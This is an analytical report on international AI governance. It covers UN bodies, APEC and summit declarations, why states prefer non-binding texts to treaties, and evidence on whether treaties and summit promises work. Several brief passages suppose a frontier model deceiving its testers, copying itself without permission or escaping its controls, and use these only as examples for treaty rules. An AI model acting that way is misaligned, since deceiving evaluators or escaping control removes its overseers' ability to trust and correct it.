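A government that finds the summits too exclusive can turn to the UN, where every member has a seat. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed by consensus to create two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise research without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting where governments discuss AI with companies, researchers and campaigners.

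The consensus ended in February 2026, when the Assembly voted 117 to two to appoint the panel's members, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The New Delhi summit opened a few days later, so it is less surprising that its declaration leaves out the UN. If the United States had endorsed the Paris statement, it would have been on record supporting the panel it voted against a year later.

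The panel published its preliminary report five days before the first Dialogue opened. It found that a few countries hold most of the computing power, which is an issue of access as much as risk. The panel's subject is therefore broader than that of the *International AI Safety Report*.

The United Nations' dialogue on AI governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The agenda in *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* included skills in high-performance computing for developing countries, as well as open software, data and models.

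The UN forum ended with a co-chairs' summary rather than a declaration. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) reports that the two co-chairs, ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia, published the 18-page document on 8 September. A co-chairs' summary records what the chairs heard, so no government has to endorse it and none can refuse. That kept everyone taking part, but nobody has agreed to anything in the document. Protecting children from AI was one of the themes that stood out, and it could be an easier place to start than human rights in general.

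The speakers differed on human rights. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on an international law blog, found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements by Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly called for AI grounded in human rights law. The post concludes that a rights-based approach divides jurisdictions. That seems right, but silence in one speech is weak evidence of opposition. Japan, for example, endorsed the Paris statement, which mentions human rights repeatedly.

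The same post argues that universal access to AI is the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. Governments like the theme, but the difficulty starts when someone has to pay for it. In New Delhi, ninety governments recognised the importance of access but did not offer to provide it.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs will have a harder job, because the Center on International Cooperation expects them to work towards common understandings on priority areas. The center also points out the UN's basic problem, that including everybody makes the process legitimate but also makes agreement harder.

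### APEC and the smaller groups

APEC's Chengdu statement is another test of what the United States, China and Russia can accept together. It praises "market-oriented and innovation-driven" policies and promises work on cross-border data flows, both of which American officials favour. It also welcomes capacity building and encourages support for open-source models with strong security, which suits China.

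Translation may have made agreement easier. The English text encourages AI development that "prioritizes security", the word the US government prefers. The Chinese text uses *anquan*, which can mean either security or safety.

Lu Chuanying, a researcher in Shanghai, predicted in CCTV News' *聚焦创新、治理、普惠 《关于促进亚太地区人工智能发展的声明》发布* (2026) that the statement would greatly influence APEC's members. The wording gives little reason to expect that. The English version uses "encourage" or "encouraged" seven times, and its clearest commitment is to hold more policy dialogues on AI.

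APEC's leaders said even less about AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. They called their text an "Outlook", the title used in Xinhua's *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026), though APEC's website has a page for the year's "Leaders' Declaration" (APEC, 2026). AI appears only three times in the Chinese text, in Chuanguan News' *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026). The leaders listed the deliberate misuse of AI as a risk to the digital economy, alongside data leaks and online fraud. They also praised APEC's existing AI initiative and noted a meeting of digital and AI ministers.

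Elsewhere the leaders wrote that "digital and emerging technologies" need investment, infrastructure and affordable energy, but they did not mention compute. They wanted to cooperate on data flows and privacy and to narrow digital divides, but set no funding amounts or dates. The next day, Xinhua's *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026) announced a separate leaders' statement on jobs, whose title also does not mention AI.

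This caution was new. A year earlier in South Korea, the leaders had adopted the APEC Artificial Intelligence Initiative for 2026 to 2030, which opens with AI's potential to "fundamentally reshape economies worldwide". But GDN Online reported that the main 2025 declaration, unlike the previous year's, did not mention multilateralism or the World Trade Organization, and that analysts saw US influence in the omission. Three months later, the New Delhi text similarly dropped mention of the UN.

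Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin also issued a "peace declaration" in Shenzhen, which includes a pledge to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks but gives no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports Putin's comment that the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. The same is true of the New Delhi text, which is probably why governments could agree on both.

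Smaller groups can go further because their members have more in common. The G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023, and in June 2025 the G7's leaders turned to helping governments and small firms adopt AI. BRICS leaders issued a statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, calling for the UN to play a central role. The G20 includes countries from both groups, but the United States boycotted its 2025 summit in Johannesburg. The United States holds the G20 presidency in 2026 and plans to host a leaders' summit in Florida in mid-December.

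### The American and Chinese approaches

The American government wants countries to adopt AI quickly, buy it from American companies and cooperate through voluntary arrangements between governments that choose each other. Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that no country can realistically build all its AI technology alone, but that "strategic autonomy alongside rapid AI adoption is achievable". He added that America wanted to help.

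There is a good case for this because American companies design most of the leading chips and models, so a country that wants the best equipment soon will probably have to deal with them, regardless of any declaration. A group like Pax Silica can also act without waiting for 190 governments to agree. But customers have little say, and Washington's restrictions on some of the newest models in 2026 gave foreign buyers reason to wonder how autonomous they would be.

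China presents itself as the defender of a universal, UN-centred process in which developing countries have an equal voice. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and Xi put the idea to APEC's leaders that autumn. China also promotes open models and training. In July 2026 it announced that it would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years, according to the state broadcaster, CCTV News. It also plans to introduce Mazu, an AI weather-warning system, in 30 countries.

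The training offer is modest. Split evenly among the 134 members of the Group of 77, it would give each about 37 places, or seven a year. Seven trained officials could still help a small ministry considerably.

The Chinese approach has its own weaknesses. Hosting an organisation in Shanghai would give China influence over its staff and agenda, as hosting a headquarters does for any country. China's emphasis on sovereignty also makes it easier for governments to keep questions about surveillance or censorship off the agenda. Both powers gain customers and allies from the help they offer. A developing country can sensibly take chips from one and training from the other, as long as neither makes it choose.

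### Switzerland's plans for Geneva

Switzerland will host the next AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The government's two priorities are using AI for innovation, prosperity and social progress, and developing and using it reliably and responsibly, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will carry out the plans.

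The summit should cost nearly six million Swiss francs, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The government accepts sponsorship but says sponsors must have no influence. Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) reported that Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, was convinced the event would succeed despite its rather small budget.

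Access to AI will be on the summit's agenda. Rösti said in July that Switzerland wanted to stress participation in AI by everyone, including developing countries, and to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses. In October the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, met India's prime minister, called India a key partner for the summit and supported fair access to AI's benefits, research and knowledge (Free Press Journal's *Swiss President Guy Parmelin Hails India's Global, AI Leadership* (2026)).

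Human rights could be harder to agree on. At the UN Dialogue, Rösti spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. He said that AI must be "firmly anchored" in human rights and named arbitrary surveillance and disinformation among the threats, as La Télé reported. The New Delhi declaration includes none of this. If the Swiss put it into a Geneva text, some of the governments that India won over may not sign. The New York Dialogue ends just under seven weeks before the summit opens, and the Swiss drafters could copy any wording on rights that governments accept there.

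## Why do states choose declarations rather than treaties?

States choose declarations mainly because officials can finish them quickly, parliaments don't have to approve them, and governments can change course later with few consequences. These reasons explain why the summit texts are not legally binding, but not why they contain so few dates, amounts or ways to check progress, since a non-binding text can include all of these. When Guzman and Meyer reviewed the subject in *International Soft Law* (2010), scholars had not agreed on why states use non-binding agreements, and some of the explanations are less flattering to governments than others.

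### Three accounts of informal agreements

Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, called informal agreements the most common and least studied form of international cooperation. They can deal with the most serious subjects, as when the United States and the Soviet Union used one to end the Cuban missile crisis.

Lipson gives four reasons for choosing an informal agreement: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to be able to change the terms later, and to reach agreement quickly. Because informal agreements are flexible, negotiators need not foresee every event that might strain them. But Lipson also thinks this flexibility has a drawback, because partners can abandon an informal agreement more easily. A ratification debate is slow, but it can bring together the officials, legislators and outside groups who later keep an agreement going.

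The wish for a low profile may explain the choice of declarations better in domestic politics, where a minister can endorse one without a debate that might show that few colleagues support it. It is a poor explanation at the summits themselves, since hosts want as much publicity as they can get.

Other political scientists grade agreements on three scales: how strongly they oblige states, how precise they are, and how far they delegate decisions to a third party such as a court. An agreement that banned training runs above 10^26 operations and let an international court hear complaints would score high on all three. Governments dislike such agreements partly because they lose control over decisions at home, and partly because they cannot predict how the rules will affect them. They can reduce both problems by weakening the agreement on any of the three scales. For example, a government might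 accept a legal duty if the wording is vague, or a precise target if it is not binding.

Raustiala (2005) argues in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* that an agreement is either legally binding or not, and that even a vague treaty is binding. He considers separately how much states must change their policies and what arrangements exist for monitoring them and responding to violations.

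An agreement's legal status does not always show how much it demands or how well it is enforced. In 2002 George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed a binding treaty on nuclear weapons that codified cuts both had already announced. Diamond traders have long rejected state law for their dealings with each other, but they enforce their rules through their own institutions and sanctions. Governments could similarly write an AI declaration that is demanding and easy to check without making it law.

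### Non-binding agreements are growing more common

The AI summit declarations are part of a wider trend towards non-binding agreements. In *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023) collected more than 3,000 such agreements between the United States and other governments. Nobody had kept a central record, so they searched public sources and sent freedom-of-information requests to more than twenty federal agencies. They found that American use of these agreements had grown faster since 2005, when a State Department lawyer had already noticed a "marked increase". The exact rate of growth is uncertain because older agreements may be harder to find.

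Binding agreements became rarer over the same period. The US Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators present for what American law calls a treaty. Presidents can also make binding *executive agreements* without that vote, sometimes with the approval of ordinary majorities in Congress and sometimes on their own authority. The table gives Bradley and colleagues' yearly averages for three presidents.

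| President | Treaties sent to the Senate per year | Executive agreements per year |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | About 23 | 257 |
| George W. Bush | About 12 | 230 |
| Barack Obama | About 5 | 148 |

Donald Trump sent the Senate only five treaties in the first three and a half years of his first term. John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, told a congressional committee that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty because getting treaties through the Senate had become "physically impossible".

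Executive agreements have also declined, even though they do not need a two-thirds Senate vote, so the Senate can't be the whole explanation. Bradley and colleagues surveyed experts and officials from more than a dozen countries and found that many had seen a similar shift. Most governments do not face a rule like the Senate's, so they must have other reasons for preferring non-binding texts.

Congress has since tried to keep better track of these agreements. Hathaway's *Nonbinding International Agreements*, a presentation for the Council of Europe, describes a recent law that requires the executive to report non-binding agreements that could significantly affect American foreign policy, and to publish most of them within 120 days. The law makes little difference to a summit declaration, which the host publishes immediately. It could matter more for an unpublicized arrangement between two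 governments' testing institutes, if officials judge it significant enough to report.

### How quickly officials approved the Paris and New Delhi texts

The European Union's internal papers show how quickly it can endorse a non-binding text. The table combines dates from two 2025 Council of the European Union documents, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* and *End of Written Procedure*. The Council represents the member states, and the European Commission negotiates for the EU.

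| Date | Step towards the Paris statement |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | The Commission tells the Council that it intends to endorse the summit's statements, as "non-binding instruments" |
| 2 December 2024 | The Council authorises the Commission to negotiate |
| 14, 21 and 31 January 2025 | Officials from the member states discuss drafts |
| 4 February 2025 | The Commission submits the final version |
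| 5 February 2025 | Member states begin voting in writing, without a meeting |
| 6 February 2025, 19:09 | Voting ends with all delegations in favour |
| 10 February 2025 | The summit opens |

The EU approved the statement just over nine weeks after authorising negotiations. Member states approved the final text two days after receiving it, but they had some influence, since the Commission had revised the statement to reflect their comments.

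Italy voted in favour but added a reservation about the planned platform for AI in the public interest. It would decide later whether to join because there were "not enough details" available. Italy could therefore help approve a statement announcing the platform without promising to take part in it.

The Commission had settled the legal form of the Paris statement eight weeks before member states first discussed a draft. Any disagreements in January therefore can't explain why the statement was non-binding, although officials may have expected them and planned accordingly. Officials may also have assumed that the summit would end with a declaration, as summits usually do.

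The New Delhi declaration was practically complete before the delegations arrived. The revised draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February 2026 contains every paragraph of the final version, dated 19 February and published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, and the promises are the same in both. The final version changes "centered" to the British spelling, corrects "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "fostering" to "foster", and adds a comma. It also drops a placeholder for the number of countries and adds the list of endorsers under a slightly different heading.

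So officials had finished negotiating the declaration before their leaders and ministers met at the summit. The label "revised" indicates that at least one earlier draft existed. These papers show how quickly governments can approve a declaration, but not how long India or France spent writing the first version.

Treaties usually take longer than declarations, even when everyone supports them. Bush and Putin signed a nuclear arms treaty in May 2002. The US Senate approved it unanimously the following March, and Russia's parliament approved it in May, almost a year after the signing. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which was open to many more countries and needed 35 ratifications, took more than ten years to come into force.

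### Does AI change too fast for a treaty?

Hathaway suggests that non-binding agreements may suit fast-moving technology better than binding ones. Governments often describe AI in ways that support this argument. Natorski finds that international texts present AI as the start of a new era, which makes older solutions seem out of date and justifies new rules and forums.

Fast change in AI is a good reason to keep technical details such as test scores out of a treaty's main text, but a weaker reason to have no treaty. A treaty from 2023 that measured danger only by training compute would already need revising. Negotiators could instead put lasting duties in the main text and the numbers in an annex that a committee can revise. For example, a treaty could require developers to report serious incidents while the committee updates the definition of "serious".

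The pace of AI development also explains little about why governments left human rights and privacy out of the New Delhi declaration, since neither becomes obsolete when a company releases a new model.

Governments have also made little use of the flexibility that declarations offer. They could have reissued the Bletchley declaration every year with a current list of dangers. Instead, each host has started a new text around its own theme, and subjects have disappeared because of politics as well as technical progress.

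Uncertainty may even favour firm rules. In *Driving with the Rearview Mirror*, a commentary on how states design institutions, Wendt (2001) distinguishes risk, where people know the possible outcomes and can estimate their chances, from deeper uncertainty, where they may not know what could happen. Wendt cites the economist Ronald Heiner, who argued that people facing deeper uncertainty may do better to follow simple, rigid rules than to keep recalculating, because they are likely to calculate badly.

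Uncertainty about what AI will do is not automatically a reason to keep every option open. A simple rule might require any developer whose model escapes its controls to tell the government within three days, and nobody would have to revise that rule for each new model. Wendt offers the idea as a possibility worth studying, and rigid rules can be bad ones.

### Disagreement over what to prevent

Governments disagree about which AI risks matter most, and a declaration lets them avoid settling the disagreement. Treaty negotiators would need to say whether a duty to prevent "harm" covered a biased hiring system, a cyberattack or a model that deceives its testers. A declaration can use a broad word like "security" that each government can interpret differently.

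Vague wording makes agreement easier but can create false expectations. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a set of basic principles for relations between their countries. According to Lipson, the document was vague and gave the false impression that the United States accepted the Soviet view of competition in other regions. The political scientist Alexander George called it partly a "pseudoagreement". The New Delhi section on secure and trusted AI carries a similar danger, because a government worried about loss of control and one worried only about hackers can each believe that the other ninety-odd endorsers share its concern.

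A state that disagrees with part of a treaty can often still join with a *reservation*, a formal statement that it does not accept a particular clause. Disagreement makes a broad AI treaty very difficult, but states might still agree on a narrower one, perhaps covering only AI help with biological weapons.

### Rivals can make serious promises without a treaty

Rivalry between the United States and China does not necessarily make a declaration weak. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as hostile to each other, yet they kept to important arms limits without a treaty in force. They announced that they would keep observing their first strategic arms agreement after it expired in October 1977. They then largely observed the limits in its successor, SALT II, although the United States never ratified it.

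SALT II limited specific categories of long-range nuclear weapons. Ronald Reagan disliked it and accused the Soviet Union of violating it, but he kept the United States within its limits until well after it would have expired. His complaints suggest that he took its promises seriously, since he would otherwise have had little reason to object to a breach.

The comparison with SALT II has an important weakness for AI. Negotiators had written it as a treaty, so both sides started with precise terms, and they could monitor each other's weapons. The United States and China have no comparable text on frontier models. The lack of precise terms is probably due more to their rivalry than to the declarations' lack of legal force.

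The relative power of states also affects the choice. In *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, Roger (2016) argues that states may disagree about how formal an international body should be, and that power helps decide whose preference wins. He studies organisations, but the argument also fits the summits, which have no founding treaty. A hundred smaller countries could write an AI treaty without the United States and China, but most frontier developers would be outside it. A government that wants both countries to sign therefore has to accept a form that both will tolerate.

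### What parliaments can and cannot explain

The Senate's two-thirds rule is a real obstacle, though Kerry exaggerated it. In 2022 the Senate approved the protocols admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO, as well as an environmental treaty amendment that limits climate-warming refrigerants. An AI treaty would need similar support from both parties, which would be hard to get if the treaty limited American companies and easier if it required little.

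The need for Senate approval of treaties probably mattered more at Bletchley in 2023 than in New Delhi in 2026. In 2023 the American government cared about frontier risk but had to consider what the Senate would accept. By 2026 the White House rejected global governance of AI, so it was unlikely to send the Senate a treaty.

Other governments also benefit from avoiding their legislatures. The EU approved the Paris statement through the Commission and the Council, without the European Parliament, which would normally have a say on a treaty. Roger argues that negotiators with more independence at home may choose informal agreements to keep that independence. Hathaway sees a problem when officials use a non-binding text to escape democratic scrutiny, and recommends publishing such texts as a partial remedy. For the AI summits, publishing drafts would help more than publishing the declarations,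 since the public could not read the New Delhi declaration until it was too late to influence it.

### The host's deadline, and a seat for companies

A summit host needs something to announce on the last day, because it invited the leaders months in advance and a failed negotiation would embarrass it publicly. With a declaration, officials can keep removing disputed phrases until enough governments agree.

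A fixed summit date does not rule out a treaty. Governments prepared two environmental texts for the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. The UN climate convention, a treaty, was opened for signature there. The other text, on forests, has an official title that begins "Non-Legally Binding Authoritative Statement of Principles". Some rich countries had wanted a forest treaty, but several developing countries feared losing control over their own resources. Both texts had the same host and deadline, so their legal status differed because of what governments were willing to accept.

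Governments negotiated the climate treaty for more than a year before the Rio summit. An AI summit host that starts drafting three months ahead has almost certainly ruled out a treaty, even if the participants might have accepted one with more time.

Another advantage of declarations is that companies and campaign groups can endorse them, whereas normally only states and international organisations can join treaties. The AI summits have made surprisingly little use of this, and no company is on the corrected Paris list or the New Delhi one.

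The wish to include companies looks like a minor reason for choosing declarations over treaties, because Natorski finds that states keep control of these negotiations even when many other groups take part. Companies made their promises in separate documents at Seoul and New Delhi, and could do the same alongside a treaty. States could also use a treaty to promise that each would regulate its own companies.

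### Do governments just want promises they can break?

Governments may also prefer declarations because breaking one has almost no consequences. A minister can get publicity from the summit now and leave a successor to keep the promise.

Guzman, a scholar of international law, treats it as a puzzle that states often choose soft law and leave monitoring and dispute procedures out of their agreements. States have few ways to enforce promises against each other, so one might expect them to make their agreements as credible as possible.

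In his explanation, even two honest governments might choose a weaker agreement if they expect occasional failures. When a company breaks an ordinary contract, a court can make it pay the other side, so the other side gains what the company loses. When a state breaks an agreement, it may lose its reputation or face retaliation, but its partner gains little from that. A stronger agreement makes violations less likely but more damaging for everyone when they happen.

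None of the summit declarations has a dispute procedure. *Why Isn't There More Soft Law?* (2008), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that soft-law agreements almost never use such procedures, so their absence can't show whether the governments behind a particular declaration were sincere.

Features that cost honest governments little are a better test. The table compares what one would expect under each explanation with what happened.

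| Evidence | If governments mainly want speed and flexibility | If they mainly want promises that cost nothing to break | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress reports | Each government reports at the next summit | Nobody has to report | No summit declaration requires national reports |
| A missed deadline | Governments explain the delay and set a new date | Governments let the subject drop | The Paris statement does not mention the missing risk thresholds |
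| Specific terms in preparatory papers | They survive unless somebody finds a technical problem | They disappear before anyone has to endorse them | India's definition of AI resources is not in the declaration |
| Work after the summit | Officials and money follow | Little follows | Governments produced the scientific report and the testing network, but little shared compute |

The first three rows support the less flattering explanation, though none is conclusive. The Paris summit had a new host, and the United States had a new administration, which could explain why the thresholds disappeared. The definition of AI resources may have been dropped because one government objected, even though many others would have kept it.

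The last row suggests that the answer differs by subject. Hathaway points out that an agreement to keep exchanging something, such as information, may not need legal force because each side keeps cooperating as long as the other does. In joint testing, for example, the Japanese institute has a reason to keep sharing its methods because the others could stop sharing theirs if it stopped.

When a rich government promises compute to a developing country, it pays for the chips, and the recipient has little to withhold if the payments stop. Suppose Malawi hires ten engineers because a donor has promised three years of computing time. If the donor withdraws after one year, Malawi still has to pay their salaries. Hathaway notes that a state making a large commitment at the start may want a binding agreement to make its partner more likely to do its part. Malawi would be that state, but the donor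 has more power to choose the form of the agreement.

Earlier drafts and ministries' budgets would provide better evidence. The three drafts of the Paris statement that EU officials discussed in January 2025 could show whether governments removed firm promises or never considered any. Budgets could show whether a ministry assigned staff to a promise after endorsing it, which would suggest that the ministry meant to keep it.

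The Geneva summit could provide a simpler test of why states choose declarations. Switzerland could propose one sentence in the summit's declaration asking every endorser to publish, a year later, what it had done about each promise. The sentence would need no ratification, could apply to any technology and would leave each government free to change its policies, so governments that refused it could not give Senate ratification or the speed of AI as their reason.

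## Would a treaty achieve more?

A treaty would probably achieve more than a declaration if it covered a narrow danger, included the few countries that build frontier models, and penalized countries that broke the rules. The only multilateral treaty on AI so far meets none of these conditions, and it was still not in force in October 2026. Research on other treaties is discouraging, but it gives some idea of which features make an agreement work. Governments could put several of these features into a declaration.

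### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. Under the convention, each country that joins "shall adopt or maintain measures" to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). Suppose a city uses AI to help decide who gets housing benefit. The national government would have to make sure that officials document the system, and that rejected applicants can learn enough to contest the decision and have somewhere to complain. It would also have to consider whether to ban any uses of AI.

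These duties are firmer than anything in the summit texts. But members must only "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country that already has suitable laws need not change anything, and some clauses are as weak as a declaration. For example, members are only "called upon" to enable controlled settings for testing AI "as appropriate", which is the closest the convention comes to a testbed. The convention does not mention frontier models, loss of control, or sharing compute with poorer countries.

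The convention's exemptions are broad. Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that those activities respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. The research exemption is reasonable for a university laboratory, but a frontier model might deceive its testers or copy itself before anyone releases it.

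Members must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each member chooses between applying the convention's obligations and taking other appropriate measures (European Commission, 2025), and it can change its choice at any time. Norway has said it will apply the obligations, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" without naming any. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) warns that unclear scope makes the law less predictable, and considers this more serious because companies play such a large part in AI.

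Twenty countries and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention by 23 October 2026, according to Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a record kept by the Dutch government. The signatories include Britain, Canada, Japan and the United States, but not China or India. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three from Council of Europe members, and the EU is not a member. If four more signatories, including three members, ratified it in December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027, less than three months before the Geneva summit.

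The table compares the convention with the summit declarations.

| Question | Convention, once in force | Summit declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Does international law bind the members? | Yes | No |
| Must governments report on what they did? | Yes, within two years of joining and periodically after that | No |
| Who checks on each government? | An independent body at home, with adequate powers and resources | Nobody |
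| What happens in a dispute? | The governments negotiate or choose another peaceful method | The texts have no procedure |
| What is the penalty for a breach? | None | None |
| How does a country leave? | It gives three to four months' notice | It ignores the text |

In practice, the convention does not yet constrain governments more than the summit declarations do. Once in force, it will do so mainly through reports and domestic oversight. It may change little in the EU, where companies already face regulation and possible fines under the AI Act. It could matter more in a country with no AI law, where campaigners could cite a legal duty instead of a minister's promise.

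### What treaties have done in other fields

Treaties outside trade and finance have mostly had no measurable effect, according to a 2022 review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Steven Hoffman, who led the review over ten years, told Democracy Without Borders that his team went through 24,096 records from 11 databases to find 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects. The team then combined results from the 82 better studies.

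*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises studies which found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did not show measurable effects. The worst results were for the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour. One possible reason is that repressive governments sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit and face few consequences for breaking them.

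Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty's governing body, was the only design choice that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is a reason to doubt the effectiveness of the Council of Europe's convention, which relies on oversight and reporting and has no sanctions.

The studies also found larger effects when they measured from the signing of a treaty than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may change how governments behave more than the later legal steps do. If so, a declaration could have some of the same effect, since governments negotiate and endorse it too. But the review did not include declarations, so it can't show that they work as well as treaties.

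The review has other limits. A study that finds no effect may have had too little data to detect one. To combine results on subjects as different as child labour and pollution, the team converted them to Z-statistics, which show how clearly an effect stands out from chance but not how large it is. Governments may also accept sanctions only in agreements they already mean to keep, which could explain the finding on enforcement. The evidence base is also smaller than some accounts suggest. *Lessons for COP30*, an article on Earth.Org, describes an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that is roughly how many treaties exist.

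### Do governments keep their summit promises?

Researchers at the University of Toronto score how well governments keep their G7 and G20 summit promises, which are not legally binding either. A government gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance and −1 for failure. The researchers then convert the average to a percentage, so 0 becomes 50 per cent.

van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, give the G7 an average of 80 per cent for the year after its 2025 summit in Canada. The previous four summits scored between 90 and 96 per cent. Two of the promises they scored were about AI, one on helping small firms adopt it (including "access to compute") and one on using it in energy systems. Both got 88 per cent. The G20 did worse. Wu and Kaur (2025), in *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report*, found average compliance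 of 70 per cent, with the United States lowest at 27 per cent, but none of the promises they scored was about AI.

These numbers look much better than the results for treaties, but the Toronto researchers measure whether a government did what it said, while the treaty studies measure whether the world changed as a result. For example, seven of the G7's eight members (the EU counts as one) got full marks for working with developing countries to close digital divides, even though very little public money for compute reached those countries during the same period.

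The percentages also overstate how fully governments kept their promises. A country that started work on every promise and finished none would score 50 per cent. The G7 scored 80 per cent overall, but 106 of the 160 separate scores behind that figure, about two in three, were for full compliance.

The scores also depend on which promises the researchers choose. They scored 20 of the G7's 148 promises and 13 of the G20's 174. Wu and Kaur explain that they look for promises governments can keep at least partly within a year, which leaves out some of the hardest. Scott, in the G7 Research Group's *G7 France*, reports that AI accounted for just over 67 per cent of the G7's 70 technology promises in 2025, or about 47. The researchers scored two of these, a small sample. Over a longer period, *G7 France* gives an average score of 74 per cent for 22 promises on digital subjects and AI, slightly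 below the G7's overall average of 78 per cent.

Vague promises are also easier to keep. The G7 scored 100 per cent for its promise to "promote" investment in quantum technology. Its lowest score, 31 per cent, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with minimum criteria. A roadmap either exists or doesn't, like the proposals on risk thresholds that ministers at Seoul had hoped to have ready for Paris. A high score for the New Delhi declaration would therefore mean very little.

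### Three precedents

In August 1975, 35 countries signed the Helsinki Final Act, which was deliberately not a treaty. Soviet leaders wanted the West to accept Europe's post-war borders, and in return they accepted passages on human rights that many people expected them to ignore. But the governments also agreed to publish the text in every country and to meet again in Belgrade in 1977. Soviet citizens could then quote their own government's promises. A group in Moscow began doing so in May 1976, and others followed elsewhere in the Soviet bloc.

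The authorities jailed many of them, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982. Historians disagree about how much Helsinki contributed to the end of communist rule, but its effect on military security is easier to trace. The Final Act called for 21 days' notice of exercises involving more than 25,000 troops. In Stockholm in 1986, the same governments reached another agreement that was not a treaty. It lowered the figure to 13,000, doubled the notice period, and allowed inspections that the host could not refuse.

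The second precedent began with the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed its members to research and exchange information on the ozone layer but set no limits on the chemicals that were destroying it. Two months later, British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. In 1987 governments added the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. *Lessons for COP30* reports that countries have now eliminated 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

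The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, and a later fund helped poorer members pay to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Chemical companies could also make substitutes. AI has no comparable safe substitute, because the skill that makes a model useful to a programmer also makes it useful to a hacker.

The third text, a voluntary code that the World Health Organization adopted in 2010, had little effect. It was meant to discourage rich countries from recruiting doctors and nurses from countries that were short of them. Researchers questioned informed people in four rich countries eleven months after its adoption and again after four years. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* reports that both times most of them had seen no significant change in policy or regulation as a direct result of the code. Governments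 are supposed to report every three years under the code, so reporting alone was evidently not enough to bring about such change.

That study draws on three conditions for a successful health treaty: governments have a selfish reason to comply, institutions encourage compliance or penalise breaches, and well-funded groups keep pressing for action. The Montreal Protocol met all three. The recruitment code asked rich countries to give up nurses they wanted, mainly for the benefit of poorer countries, so they had little selfish reason to comply. The summits' promises on access to AI have the same problem.

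### The case for binding AI rules

Supporters of an AI treaty usually want *red lines*, which are uses or abilities of AI that no country or company may pursue. Examples might include giving AI control of nuclear weapons or building models that copy themselves without permission. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter launched at the UN in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, they have not done so.

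The main argument for binding rules is that a developer in a race has little reason to slow down alone. A company that delays a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a government may fear that its army will fall behind a rival's. Each would lose less by stopping if it could be confident that the others would stop too. In this respect, severe AI risk resembles disarmament. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that independent inspection matters in disarmament because every state has an interest in the others keeping their word. Human rights treaties lack that mutual interest, so they rely on reporting and complaints. A treaty on biased hiring software would probably work like a human rights treaty, whereas a treaty on models that can help build a biological weapon could work more like an arms agreement.

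A treaty can also strengthen a government that wants to regulate. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* points out that the WHO's tobacco treaty was very important when Uruguay defended its tobacco controls before a tribunal. A small country that blocked an unsafe AI product might one day need similar help.

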